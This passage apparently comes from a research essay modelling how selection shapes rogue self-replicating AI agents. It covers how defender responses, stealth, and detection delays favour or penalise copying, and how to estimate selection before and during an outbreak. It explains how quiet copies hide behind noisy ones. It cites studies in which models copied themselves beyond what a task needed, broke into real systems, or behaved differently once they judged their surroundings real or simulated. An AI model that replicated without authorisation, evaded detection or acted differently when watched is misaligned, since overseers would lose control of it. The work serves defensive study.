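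A population that rents its GPUs might run out of customers before it runs out of GPUs. If thousands of copies offer the same services, each will earn less. Suppose copies spend 27% of their time copying and 5% of them disappear each day. Their numbers stop growing once competition has cut what a copy can earn by working full time from $60 to about $48 a day. A variant that spends only 12% of its time copying can still grow at $48, and does so until earnings fall to about $40. By then the original type can't pay its rent. As with machines, the type that can live on the least wins, and it copies less than the type that did best when work was plentiful.

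*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* predicts that the number of rogue AIs will level off, much as an endemic virus does. The effect on selection would depend on why it levelled off. If the agents have run out of machines, the type with the highest b/d outcompetes the others. If defenders hold the population at 1% of machines by removing all types at the same extra rate, 99% of machines are still free, and the p = 4 variant keeps gaining almost 0.10 a day. A defender who saw only a flat total couldn't tell which was happening.

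## Who bears the cost when defenders respond

Defenders who notice a copying agent can act against that agent alone or against every agent like it. If a hosting company closes the agent's account, only that agent's lineage is affected. If the company makes all its customers verify their identity again, lineages that nobody had noticed may lose their accounts too. Both responses reduce the number of copies, but the general check doesn't disadvantage the lineage that caused the alarm relative to its rivals.

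### Costs that cancel out

A loss that removes the same share of every type's copies each day cancels out of s, as the background loss h does. If an eager variant's attempts set off an alarm, and the general clean-up that follows adds 0.10 a day to both types' loss rates, both grow more slowly but s stays the same.

Defenders often combine targeted and general responses. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which was ordinary malware and not an AI agent, spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, using stolen developer credentials. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the infected packages were removed and npm moved to tighten its login requirements for publishing. Removing the packages hurt only that worm, whereas stricter logins would hamper any worm that relied on stolen credentials.

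A response that reaches every type doesn't always reduce each type's growth by the same amount. Patching machines, for example, slows the growth of eager copiers more, because they make more of the copies that need a free machine. The model below omits this effect and treats shared harm as extra losses of running copies.

### The shared fraction

The shared fraction, σ, is the part of the cost of being noticed that falls on all types and not only on the type that defenders noticed. At σ = 0 each type pays for its own visibility, as in the earlier model where growth peaked at p = 4. At σ = 1 all types pay equally, whoever caused the alarm. With the same invented numbers as before,

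b = 0.4√p

d = 0.05 + 0.1 × [(1 − σ) × own p + σ × average p]

If every copy has the same drive to replicate, the average p equals each copy's own p, so d is 0.05 + 0.1p whatever the value of σ. In a mixed population, σ changes how the types divide the losses.

The average p is the same for the variant and the resident, so it drops out when one growth rate is subtracted from the other:

s = 0.4 × (√p(variant) − √p(resident)) − 0.1 × (1 − σ) × (p(variant) − p(resident))

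Selection favors more drive until a small increase adds as much to a type's own losses as to its copying. That happens at p = 4/(1 − σ)².

| Shared fraction (σ) | Drive that selection favors (p) | Growth rate once all copies have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +0.35 |
| 0.25 | 7.1 | +0.31 |
| 0.4 | 11.1 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 25 | −0.55 |

Once σ passes about 0.48, selection pushes drive to a level at which the whole population shrinks.

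### Selection toward collapse

With σ at 0.5, the population could get there in three steps, each of which benefits the type that takes it:

| Resident's drive | Variant's drive | s | Population growth before | Population growth after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 9 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 16 | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

In the last step, a rare variant with p = 16 grows at 0.30 a day while the resident grows at 0.25. As the variant spreads, the average p rises from 9 to 16, and the shared part of everyone's loss rate rises from 0.45 to 0.80. Once the variant has taken over, it shrinks at 0.05 a day. A copy that went back to p = 9 would also shrink, at 0.10 a day, because the shared part of its loss rate would still be 0.80. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

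Two things could prevent the collapse. An agent can't spend more than all of its time copying, so p can reach 16 only if the resident spends no more than about 6% of its time copying. If the resident spends 10%, p can't exceed 10, and at that level the population still grows at 0.21 a day. Defenders might also relax once few copies remain and alarms become rare. If they stopped the clean-up, the survivors could start growing again. The model doesn't allow for this because it ties the shared cost to the average drive, not to the number of copies.

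A shortage of machines would slow the collapse but not prevent it. In the earlier crowding model, with σ now at 0.5, a variant with slightly more drive can still invade at every steady state. The population occupies 62.5% of machines when p is 1, 44% when p is 4, 21% when p is 9, and none by p = 15. But at p = 4, a variant with 20% more drive has an s of only 0.003 and takes nearly eight months to double its odds, which is too long for defenders to wait.

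The value of σ also depends on which types share a network. If one type has a company's network to itself, even an indiscriminate sweep of that network hits only that type. Compared with types elsewhere, it then bears all the losses its own visibility causes. Shared losses therefore favor eager copiers most when different types share a network.

### Removing the most visible copies first

Defenders with limited time may go after the most visible copies. That makes a strong drive a disadvantage, but it can let quieter copies multiply faster, an effect ecologists call competitive release. In the crowding model with σ = 0, a population settled at p = 4 leaves 56% of machines free, and a quiet variant with p = 0.25 grows at about 0.04 a day, doubling in 18 days. If defenders removed all the eager copies and nothing else, every machine would be open to the quiet ones, and they would grow at 0.125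 a day, doubling in under six days.

Eager copies can also shield quiet ones by keeping responders busy. Suppose a team can investigate 20 alerts a day and starts with the most serious. If eager copies set off 30 serious alerts a day, the team never gets to the minor alerts that quiet copies cause. The protection ends when the eager copies are gone, unless the team takes the drop in alerts to mean the outbreak is over.

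Among human intruders, those who try to stay hidden last longer. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detection was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). If the chance of detection were constant over time, those medians would correspond to detection rates of about 0.05 and 0.006 a day. Cases involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days (Mandiant, 2026, *M-Trends 2026 Report*). Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators who find such an intruder may be unable to trace related ones, which would lower the number of linked removals.

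The gap between the two medians is only a rough measure of the benefit of stealth. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the attackers themselves told the victim about the attack, which shortens the overall median for reasons unrelated to how noisy the intruders were. But the data also leave out intruders whom nobody has found, so the true advantage of staying quiet could be larger.

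### Vaccines that don't block transmission

Vaccine research has examined how interventions change which strains do best. A "leaky" vaccine protects the host from illness or death but doesn't stop the host from catching and spreading the infection. In the models in *Imperfect vaccination*, by Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues, vaccines that slow a parasite's growth inside the host select for higher virulence, which may prevent eradication, while vaccines that make infection less likely select against virulence. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions*, a 2015 commentary, explains that a leaky vaccine reduces what the parasite loses by exploiting its host more heavily.

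In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) tested a central prediction of this theory on Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. They infected vaccinated and unvaccinated birds with five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days, before they had shed much virus. Vaccination reduced the total amount of the mildest strain that birds shed. But it kept birds with the deadliest strain alive long enough to shed several orders of magnitude more virus, so vaccinated birds shed more of the deadliest strain than of the mildest.

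The researchers then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains passed the virus to none of their companions, but vaccinated birds passed it to all of theirs, and those companions died. A third strain, which took just one day longer to kill half the unvaccinated birds, spread to all the companions even without vaccination.

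For agents, the equivalent of a leaky vaccine would be a measure that makes copying less noticeable without making it less successful. For example, software might automatically repair whatever a break-in disrupts and alert no one. The owner has less trouble, but the agent goes on copying with less risk. The illustrative model gives quite different results for different interventions:

| Intervention | Drive that selection favors (p) | Growth rate at that drive |
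|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +0.35 |
| Repairs that halve the detection hazard | 16 | +0.75 |
| Removal of an extra 0.20 of all copies a day | 4 | +0.15 |
| Detection of copying twice as good | 1 | +0.15 |
| Patches on half of all machines | 1 | +0.05 |

Selection favors the same drive, p = 16, whether the detection hazard is halved or half of it is shared among all types. In both cases, a type bears only half the original hazard from its own visibility. But halving eliminates the rest of the hazard, so the population booms, while sharing spreads the rest across the whole population, which declines.

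Read and colleagues showed in chickens that vaccination can keep deadly strains of the virus in circulation, but they state that their data don't show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve. The poultry industry changed in other ways over the same period, and the lifespan of chickens raised for meat halved, which would also favor faster-killing strains. The review *Livestock disease resilience* notes that there is still no direct evidence that vaccines drive the virus toward higher virulence. It also describes an experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they had caught the virus from vaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* suggests that this is because vaccinated birds often carry less virus and so pass on a smaller dose.

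Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, object that the theory relies heavily on a particular trade-off between transmission, death and recovery, and consider other possible limits on transmission. This objection is stronger for agents. A deadly strain of Marek's virus limits its own spread by killing the bird, but an agent seldom destroys the machine it runs on. It loses copies because someone notices them, and a careful agent may be able to copy more without being noticed more. For such an agent, a measure that made copying less visible would do little to favor a stronger drive. Defenders can also change their response when they see copying increase, whereas a vaccinated bird's protection doesn't adapt to the strain it meets.

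### The delay before the penalty

A successful attempt adds a copy at once, but the removals it provokes may come days or weeks later. In a lineage growing at rate r, a copy gained today has become e^(r × delay) copies by the time defenders act. If new copies start work immediately, one more attempt therefore raises growth if

f > q × u × L × e^(−r × delay)

Suppose a lineage is growing at 0.25 a day on easy targets, and that 100 further attempts on harder ones would yield one new copy and lead to 1.5 removals. The extra attempts reduce growth if removal is instant, but increase it if removal takes more than about 1.6 days. If removal takes 14 days, the 1.5 removals count for about as much as losing 0.05 copies today.

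The delay helps the agent only if its newer copies survive the response. If defenders also trace and remove every copy that the noticed agent and its descendants made during the delay, removals grow as fast as the lineage does, and the advantage of copying early disappears.

The response to the Slammer worm of January 2003 is an extreme example of defenders acting late. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm from 2001. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved network congestion but came too late to limit the spread.

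Slammer also shows how copies can impose costs on one another without any help from defenders. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, explain that each copy sent out probes as fast as its connection allowed, so copies soon had to compete for bandwidth. The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes. A more restrained variant would have slowed its own spread while leaving much of the saved bandwidth to its rivals. (The outbreak is not evidence about selection itself, because nobody compared types with different levels of drive.)

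How quickly defenders must react depends on whether they act against one copy or all of them. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, also from 2003, simulated a worm like Code Red in a population of 360,000 vulnerable machines. They compared blocking each infected machine by its address with blocking all traffic that matched the worm's signature, a recognizable pattern in its code. The table gives the longest reaction time that kept infections within the stated limit for 24 hours, in 95% of simulated outbreaks:

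| Response | Code Red's speed, 1% limit | Ten times as fast, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block each infected machine | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Block the worm's signature | 2 hours | 18 minutes |

Blocking by signature gives defenders about six times as long, because the first detection protects against every copy with the same signature. This also means that variants can share the penalty. If a quiet variant and an eager one have the same signature, an alarm about the eager one stops both, so the response that works best against an outbreak may do little to select against a stronger drive. If their signatures differ, the block penalizes only the variant that defenders noticed, and σ is close to zero.

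Guan and colleagues' AI worm makes a new plan for each target, so its break-ins might share no signature, though defenders could still recognize copies that install the same model file by that file. The worm also spread over days instead of minutes, which would give people time to respond.

But a fast response can't make up for gaps in coverage. The times in the table assume that every uninfected machine takes part in the blocking. In another simulation, where only the 100 largest internet providers took part, the worm ten times as fast as Code Red infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted.

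Some defenses avoid the delay. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each computer can connect to machines it hasn't contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little disruption to legitimate use. The limit would slow only agents that try to exceed it, so it would reduce the advantage of a stronger drive before anyone detected a copy.

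### How fast defenders respond now

Recent worms have again outpaced the people trying to stop them. The Shai-Hulud outbreak began with a package altered on September 14, 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), and npm quickly removed at least 25 infected packages belonging to the security company CrowdStrike. Uploads of a new version began on a Friday that November, and a researcher first noticed them late on Sunday, CyberScoop reports. That version infected almost 500 packages. In 2026 a related worm infected more than 440 packages in under four hours, according to CyberScoop's *Massive supply-chain attack compromises 440 packages under four hours*.

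CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals who break into a company now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant's median time to detection is 14 days, nearly 700 times that average. The comparison is rough because the companies studied different sets of intrusions, and because moving to another machine isn't the same as installing a working agent there.

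Patching is slower still. Organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 the year before, and had fully patched only 26% of such flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. A lineage that doubled every week would grow about 70-fold in 43 days. Meanwhile, attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

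The delay comes from the growing number of flaws to fix, not from defenders doing less. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzes more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's report. The median time from detecting an instance of a flaw to fixing it held steady at nine days, and organizations fixed more instances than ever. But the number of instances needing attention had grown almost eightfold in four years. Of the instances of known exploited flaws, 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon. Qualys sells tools for this work, and Abbasi uses the figures to argue for automating it.

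These figures mostly describe human attackers and ordinary malware in 2025, so they are only a rough guide to the delays rogue agents would face. For a lineage growing at 0.25 a day, a removal delayed by 14 days has 3% of the weight of an immediate one. A removal delayed by two days, about the time Hugging Face took to cut off its intruders, has 61%. If defenders removed copies within half an hour, each removal would keep more than 99% of its weight, and an agent would gain almost nothing by copying itself before defenders responded.

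## Estimating s before an outbreak

Before an outbreak there are no rogue copies to count, but researchers could still estimate s in three ways. They could measure the components of s separately and combine them, have two variants compete in a sealed network, or let a population of agents evolve and see which traits spread.

| Approach | What researchers measure | How they compute s | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
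| Combining the parts | Gains, losses and costs per attempt | Extra attempts × net gain per attempt | Effects of one type on another |
| Sealed competition | Numbers of two variants over time | Slope of the log odds | Anything missing from the test network |
| Evolution | Traits and numbers of descendants | Link between the two | Real copying and removal, if fixed rules replace them |

### Combining the parts

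If new copies start work at once and free machines are plentiful, s is the number of extra attempts a day multiplied by (f − q × u × L), the copies gained per attempt minus the copies lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best guess for f is 1%, with a 90% range of 0.5% to 2%, and the best guess for the loss, q × u × L, is 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 2.5%. Both are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

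Selection favors a stronger drive, meaning s is positive, if the gain divided by the loss is above 1. The best guess for this ratio is 2, which has a logarithm of 0.69. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of ln(2)/1.645 = 0.42, and the logarithm of the loss has one of ln(5)/1.645 = 0.98. If the two errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of √(0.42² + 0.98²) = 1.07. A ratio of 1 has a logarithm of zero, which is 0.65 standard deviations below the center, so the chance that s is positive is about 74%.

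The loss accounts for 84% of the variance. The next table gives the chance that s is positive if researchers learn more about one quantity and the best guesses stay the same:

| What researchers learn | Chance that s is positive |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 74% |
| The exact gain | 76% |
| The loss to within a factor of 2 | 88% |
| The exact loss | 95% |

More replication trials would therefore barely improve this forecast. Trials like those in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* measure success rates on vulnerable machines, and about six successes are enough to estimate a rate to within a factor of 2. At an f of 1%, that takes about 600 attempts. Six removals would take about 1,200 attempts if each removal eliminated one copy. But even thousands of attempts wouldn't show whether the defenders in the test behave like defenders elsewhere.

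The loss is also the product of three uncertain numbers, q, u and L. If each is uncertain by a factor of 2.5 and their errors are independent, the loss is uncertain by a factor of about 5. But the errors may well be correlated, because a company that watches its network closely is probably also quick to remove what it finds and to trace related copies. If all three numbers are too high or too low together, the loss is uncertain by a factor of about 16, and the chance that s is positive falls to 65%.

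A 74% chance also doesn't show how lopsided the outcomes are, because an attempt can add at most one copy but can expose many. With two extra attempts a day and f at 1%, s is +0.018 a day at the bottom of the range for the loss and −0.030 at the top.

Researchers can include costs in the same sum by converting them to copies. In the earlier budget example, an agent could earn $60 a day and a new copy cost $100. A five-minute attempt costs such an agent about $0.20 in lost earnings, or 0.2% of a copy. If the agent is short of money, its best-guess net gain per attempt drops from 0.5% of a copy to 0.3%.

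The biggest errors may come from something the formula leaves out. With the two-day setup delay from the earlier example, s is positive only if f exceeds about 2.2 times the loss. Including this delay lowers the chance that s is positive from 74% to 46%, using the same measurements.

Microbiologists often estimate a strain's fitness from how fast it grows by itself, which is quick and cheap to measure. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) cites tests in which these growth rates were not enough to predict how strains fared against each other. Summaries of the whole growth curve predict this better, but they also fail when strains feed or poison one another. Rogue agents could similarly help or harm one another, for instance by sharing stolen credentials or by drawing defenders to a network where other types are running.

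Measuring traits separately can still predict the direction of selection. Before their experiment on phage λ, Berngruber and colleagues measured the two traits the mutation was known to affect and took the other values from published work. They ran 10,000 simulations with varying values and derived three predictions, including that selection would reverse as uninfected bacteria ran out. The experiment confirmed all three, but the model was less accurate about the course of the early epidemic. Benhamou and colleagues later traced this error to the model's assumption that bacteria burst as soon as they are infected. Adding the delay between infection and bursting made the model fit much better.

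### Competition in a sealed network

A direct competition can estimate s without listing every part of s in advance. The best-known example is Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, in which twelve populations of *E. coli* have been evolving since 1988. Researchers measure how much a population has improved by making it compete with its ancestor.

*A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) describes the procedure for competing two strains. Only one strain can digest the sugar arabinose, so the two form colonies of different colors on a special plate. The experiment's growth medium contains no arabinose, and the difference doesn't affect growth there. Both strains first spend a day in the test conditions to adjust. The researchers then mix equal volumes, count a sample immediately, and count another after 24 hours.

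Lenski's group divides one strain's growth by the other's, the practice that Chevin criticizes. The same four counts also give s, if researchers subtract instead:

s = [ln(final variants / initial variants) − ln(final residents / initial residents)] / days

Suppose a sealed network starts with 50 variants and 50 residents, and after ten days holds 180 variants and 110 residents. Then s = (1.28 − 0.79)/10, or 0.049 a day. With more than two counts, researchers can plot the logarithm of the odds against time and fit a line, whose slope is s.

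Fink and Manhart show that dividing by generations instead of days can change which variant seems fitter when a variant affects the resident's growth. For example, suppose that over ten days one variant has a logarithmic growth of 1.2 while the resident has 1.0. A second variant provokes a clean-up that slows both types' growth, so it grows by 0.75 and its resident by 0.60. The first variant has the higher s per day (0.020 against 0.015), but the second has the higher s per resident generation (0.25 against 0.20, with generations measured in natural-log units). If the clean-up makes the resident shrink, s per resident generation is meaningless.

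A comparison of two types can measure drive only if both are equally able to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on tasks such as keeping a busy online service fast, where an agent could start more copies of itself but had no explicit instruction to do so. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made 66 copies in total, exceeding what the task required in every trial, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded the requirement.

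These two models would still be a poor pair for a competition, because they differ in much besides drive. Copying in that test also required only a routine, permitted command, so a perfect score doesn't show equal ability at harder tasks. A closer pair from the same study is Qwen3-32b with and without its reasoning mode, which made 38 and 44 copies, but reasoning can affect ability too. The cleanest pair would differ only in how much time they are instructed to spend on copying. Before the competition, researchers could give both groups the same instruction and check that their success rates match.

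They would also have to measure the drive to replicate in the test network itself. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini made too many copies fell from 60% to zero. For Qwen3-32b without reasoning, it fell only from 100% to 70%.

Labels need checking as well. *E. coli* strains with Lenski's arabinose marker grew poorly without oxygen, so *Dynamics and genetic diversification of Escherichia coli during experimental adaptation* used a different marker, which had no clear effect with or without oxygen. A tag that identifies an agent's lineage might similarly make the agent easier for defenders to spot. Researchers can check by running two identical groups under different tags. If the tags don't favor either group, s should be near zero.

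A sealed test also needs defenders who look for copies and remove them. Running it with and without defenders would separate the effect of copying on s from the effect of losses. In the earlier example, a variant makes 0.07 more copies a day than the resident and loses 0.02 more. If detection causes all of the extra loss, s would be 0.07 without defenders and 0.05 with them.

Researchers could estimate the shared fraction, σ, by comparing how the types grow in a shared network and in separate ones. In the illustrative model with σ = 0.5, types with p = 4 and p = 1 differ in growth by 0.10 a day when each has its own network. In a shared network, s is 0.25, because part of the harm from the variant's visibility now falls on the resident.

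Scarcity can reverse the sign of s, so researchers would need to estimate s separately at each level of scarcity, from an empty network to one where most machines are already occupied or patched at the start. Varying the starting mix of the two types would show whether s also depends on which type is more common.

Estimating s requires repeated runs because chance affects copying and removal. The closest existing test bed is the 33-machine network that Guan and colleagues built. At the growth rates in the earlier example, 0.25 and 0.30 a day, three copies of each type would fill such a network in about six days. An estimate from a single run would have a standard error of roughly 0.16 a day, three times the true s of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.025 would take at least 40 runs. Starting with ten copies of each type and running for two weeks would reduce a single run's error to about 0.04,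 but the copies would need about 1,000 machines by the end.

When one type is much fitter, few of the other type remain to be counted, which makes s hard to estimate. Wiser and Lenski try to count at least 20 colonies of the rarer strain. They ran 480 competitions to test whether starting with more of the weaker strain, or using an opponent of intermediate fitness, would give more precise results. Neither did, for evolved bacteria that grew up to about 1.8 times as fast as their ancestor. For agents, a larger network would probably help more than changing the starting mix, since 33 machines can't hold 20 copies of each type.

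Researchers can't rely on the agents' own records for the counts. Guan and colleagues checked each machine independently because their worm sometimes changed its own code. The worm's copies also pooled what they learned. If two competing types did this with each other, the resident would benefit from the variant's extra effort and s would shrink, so each type would need its own channel for sharing.

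A sealed test could simulate break-ins by admitting a copy to the network with a preset probability, which researchers could vary to represent easy and hard targets. This would be safer than using real break-ins and would still show how effort affects copying, delays and exposure. But f would then be an assumption, and the measured s applies only to the defenders and machines in the test, whether or not the break-ins are real.

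### Letting agents evolve

In a competition, researchers choose which variants to compare. They could instead start with one type of agent, let its copies vary, and see what selection favors. Berngruber and colleagues chose competition for their virus because evolution from new mutations depends too much on chance for quantitative predictions. Letting copies vary is useful for finding traits that nobody thought to test.

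*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In every round, all 20 had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero was removed. The model then created a replacement by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

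The researchers also ran a version without selection, in which two agents chosen at random were replaced each round by rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Each of the three conditions had ten runs:

| Average over ten runs | Market for accuracy | Market for few tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
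| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although that market neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model is more accurate when it writes out its steps, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

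The same could happen to the drive to replicate. If agents with a stronger drive also tend to be more persistent, for example, selection for persistence would raise the drive even if extra copying brought no advantage. A competition between agents that differ only in drive couldn't reveal this, because it breaks the link between drive and other traits.

The runs without selection also help avoid crediting selection with changes that would have happened anyway. Accuracy and token use rose in these runs too, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, although neither rise was statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

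Chance also had a strong effect in such small populations. A founding lineage starts with 5% of the agents, so growing to 93% in 25 rounds corresponds to an s of about 0.2 per round. But even without selection, the largest lineage reached 32%, which gives an apparent s of 0.09. Computing s for whichever lineage ends up largest will therefore suggest an advantage even when its growth was due only to chance.

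None of these figures estimates s for rogue agents. The agents in the experiment never copied themselves. The market's rules determined which agents left descendants, so an agent couldn't gain by trying harder to replicate, and no defender was looking for it. The rules also kept the population at 20 whether or not the agents could support themselves. At the end, the average agent in the token market, at 160 tokens per answer, was still losing 60 units a round. That population would have been shrinking without free replacements, each of which came with 1,000 units. The average agent in the accuracy market, by contrast, had gone from losing 215 units a round to earning 70.

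An evolution experiment could estimate s if the agents did their own copying in a sealed network with defenders. Researchers would record each agent's drive, how many descendants it left, and how much their drive differed from its own. The Price equation from evolutionary theory splits the change in average drive into the effect of selection, which is the covariance between drive and relative fitness, and the average change in drive between parent and offspring.

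For example, suppose half the agents have p = 1 and each leave two descendants in a week, while the other half have p = 1.2 and each leave 2.4. Then s is ln(2.4/2)/7, or 0.026 a day. Selection raises the average drive from 1.10 to about 1.11. If rewriting the prompts also adds 0.05 to each descendant's drive, the average reaches 1.16, and more than four fifths of the increase comes from the rewriting.

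### A theory of self-designing AIs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from this equation and asks what changes when AIs design their successors. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore models evolution as a tree in which each program can lead to new ones but never back to an earlier one. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

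In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise, because a program can do well and still design poor successors. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while every program in a rival lineage has a fitness of 2. The first lineage leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 3 to 8 after three. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the geometric mean across generations of the descendants' average fitness. A short competition test can't measure this exponent, so it would rank the first program higher.

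Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Rogue agents that pass on fixed weights and instructions might come close to meeting the second condition. But s measures how fast selection changes the population, and the proof only covers where the population ends up.

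The theory also treats each program's fitness as fixed. A rogue agent's growth rate would change as machines filled up or defenders responded, and these changes can reverse the sign of s. Harris leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AIs, and lineages in the theory can't adjust their designs to what others are doing.

In Harris's theory, people control each lineage's fitness by deciding how much computing power it gets, so s follows from their decisions. Rogue agents would take or buy computing power themselves, and their fitness would depend on how often they succeeded and how often someone stopped them. One could replace the human allocations in Harris's equations with measured growth rates, but the theory doesn't predict those rates.

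Harris shows that if evaluators reward AIs both for real ability and for successfully deceiving them, evolution maximizes both traits under the conditions for convergence, provided their effects add up and they are inherited independently. Harris suggests that objective criteria would remove the selection for deceiving human judges. In a test of replication, researchers could select lineages solely by their number of working copies, and count the copies with checks that the agents can't alter.

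## Estimating s during an outbreak

Once copies are spreading, defenders can estimate s from the ones they catch. They sort the captured copies into types, count each type at two or more times, and calculate how fast the odds of one type against another change. Getting a good sample is harder than doing the calculation, because the sample contains only copies that somebody noticed.

### From captured copies to types

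A captured copy comes with the weights, instructions and stored notes it inherited. Copies with the same notes probably belong to the same lineage. Shared weights are weaker evidence, since many unrelated agents may have downloaded the same public model.

Investigators can then measure each lineage's drive in a sealed test. One run per lineage isn't enough, because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In one incident, a model stopped its attack when it realized its surroundings were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the incident, the model usually kept attacking.

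Agents may also behave differently in a test than in the field. In a simulated recreation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Investigators should therefore check a drive measured in a test against field data, such as the number of copying attempts logged on machines where they found copies.

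### The slope of the log odds

Suppose defenders catch 200 copies on day 0, of which 20 are high-drive, and another 200 on day 14, of which 60 are high-drive. The odds rise from 20/180 to 60/140, a factor of 3.86, so

s = ln(3.86) / 14 = 0.096 a day

The logarithm of that factor has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/180 + 1/60 + 1/140) = 0.28. Taking 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval for s of 0.057 to 0.136 a day. The 20 high-drive copies from day 0 account for almost two thirds of the variance, so catching more residents would barely narrow the interval.

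With more than two samples, investigators can fit a line to the log odds, as in a sealed competition. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual way to estimate s for new variants of the COVID-19 virus. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* describes an extension for more than two types, multinomial logistic regression, which compares every type with one fixed reference type.

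A fixed reference matters because the mix of competing types changes. If investigators lump all other types together as "the resident", a variant's s will fall when a third, fitter type spreads. In *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants*, van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) saw the estimated advantage of the Beta variant shrink over two months, probably because Delta was replacing the variants Beta competed with.

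Small advantages take time to detect. With 200 captures per sample and a variant that starts at 10%, it takes about 12 days to distinguish a measured s of 0.05 a day from zero, and about 30 days for an s of 0.02. A lineage growing at 0.25 a day would grow 20-fold in those 12 days.

### When eager copies are easier to catch

Let c be the chance of catching a high-drive copy divided by the chance of catching a resident. It will usually be above 1, because high-drive copies make more attempts to replicate. The odds of high-drive to resident copies in the sample are c times the true odds. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) derive the same correction for viruses in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, and note that it requires only the ratio of the two chances.

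If c is 3 on both days, high-drive copies really make up 3.6% of the population on day 0 and 12.5% on day 14, instead of 10% and 30%. But the odds still rise by a factor of 3.86, so the slope is unaffected. A bias in the slope arises only if c changes:

measured slope = s + ln(c at the end / c at the start) / days

| c on day 0 | c on day 14 | Bias per day | True s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.096 |
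| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.078 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.078 | 0.175 |

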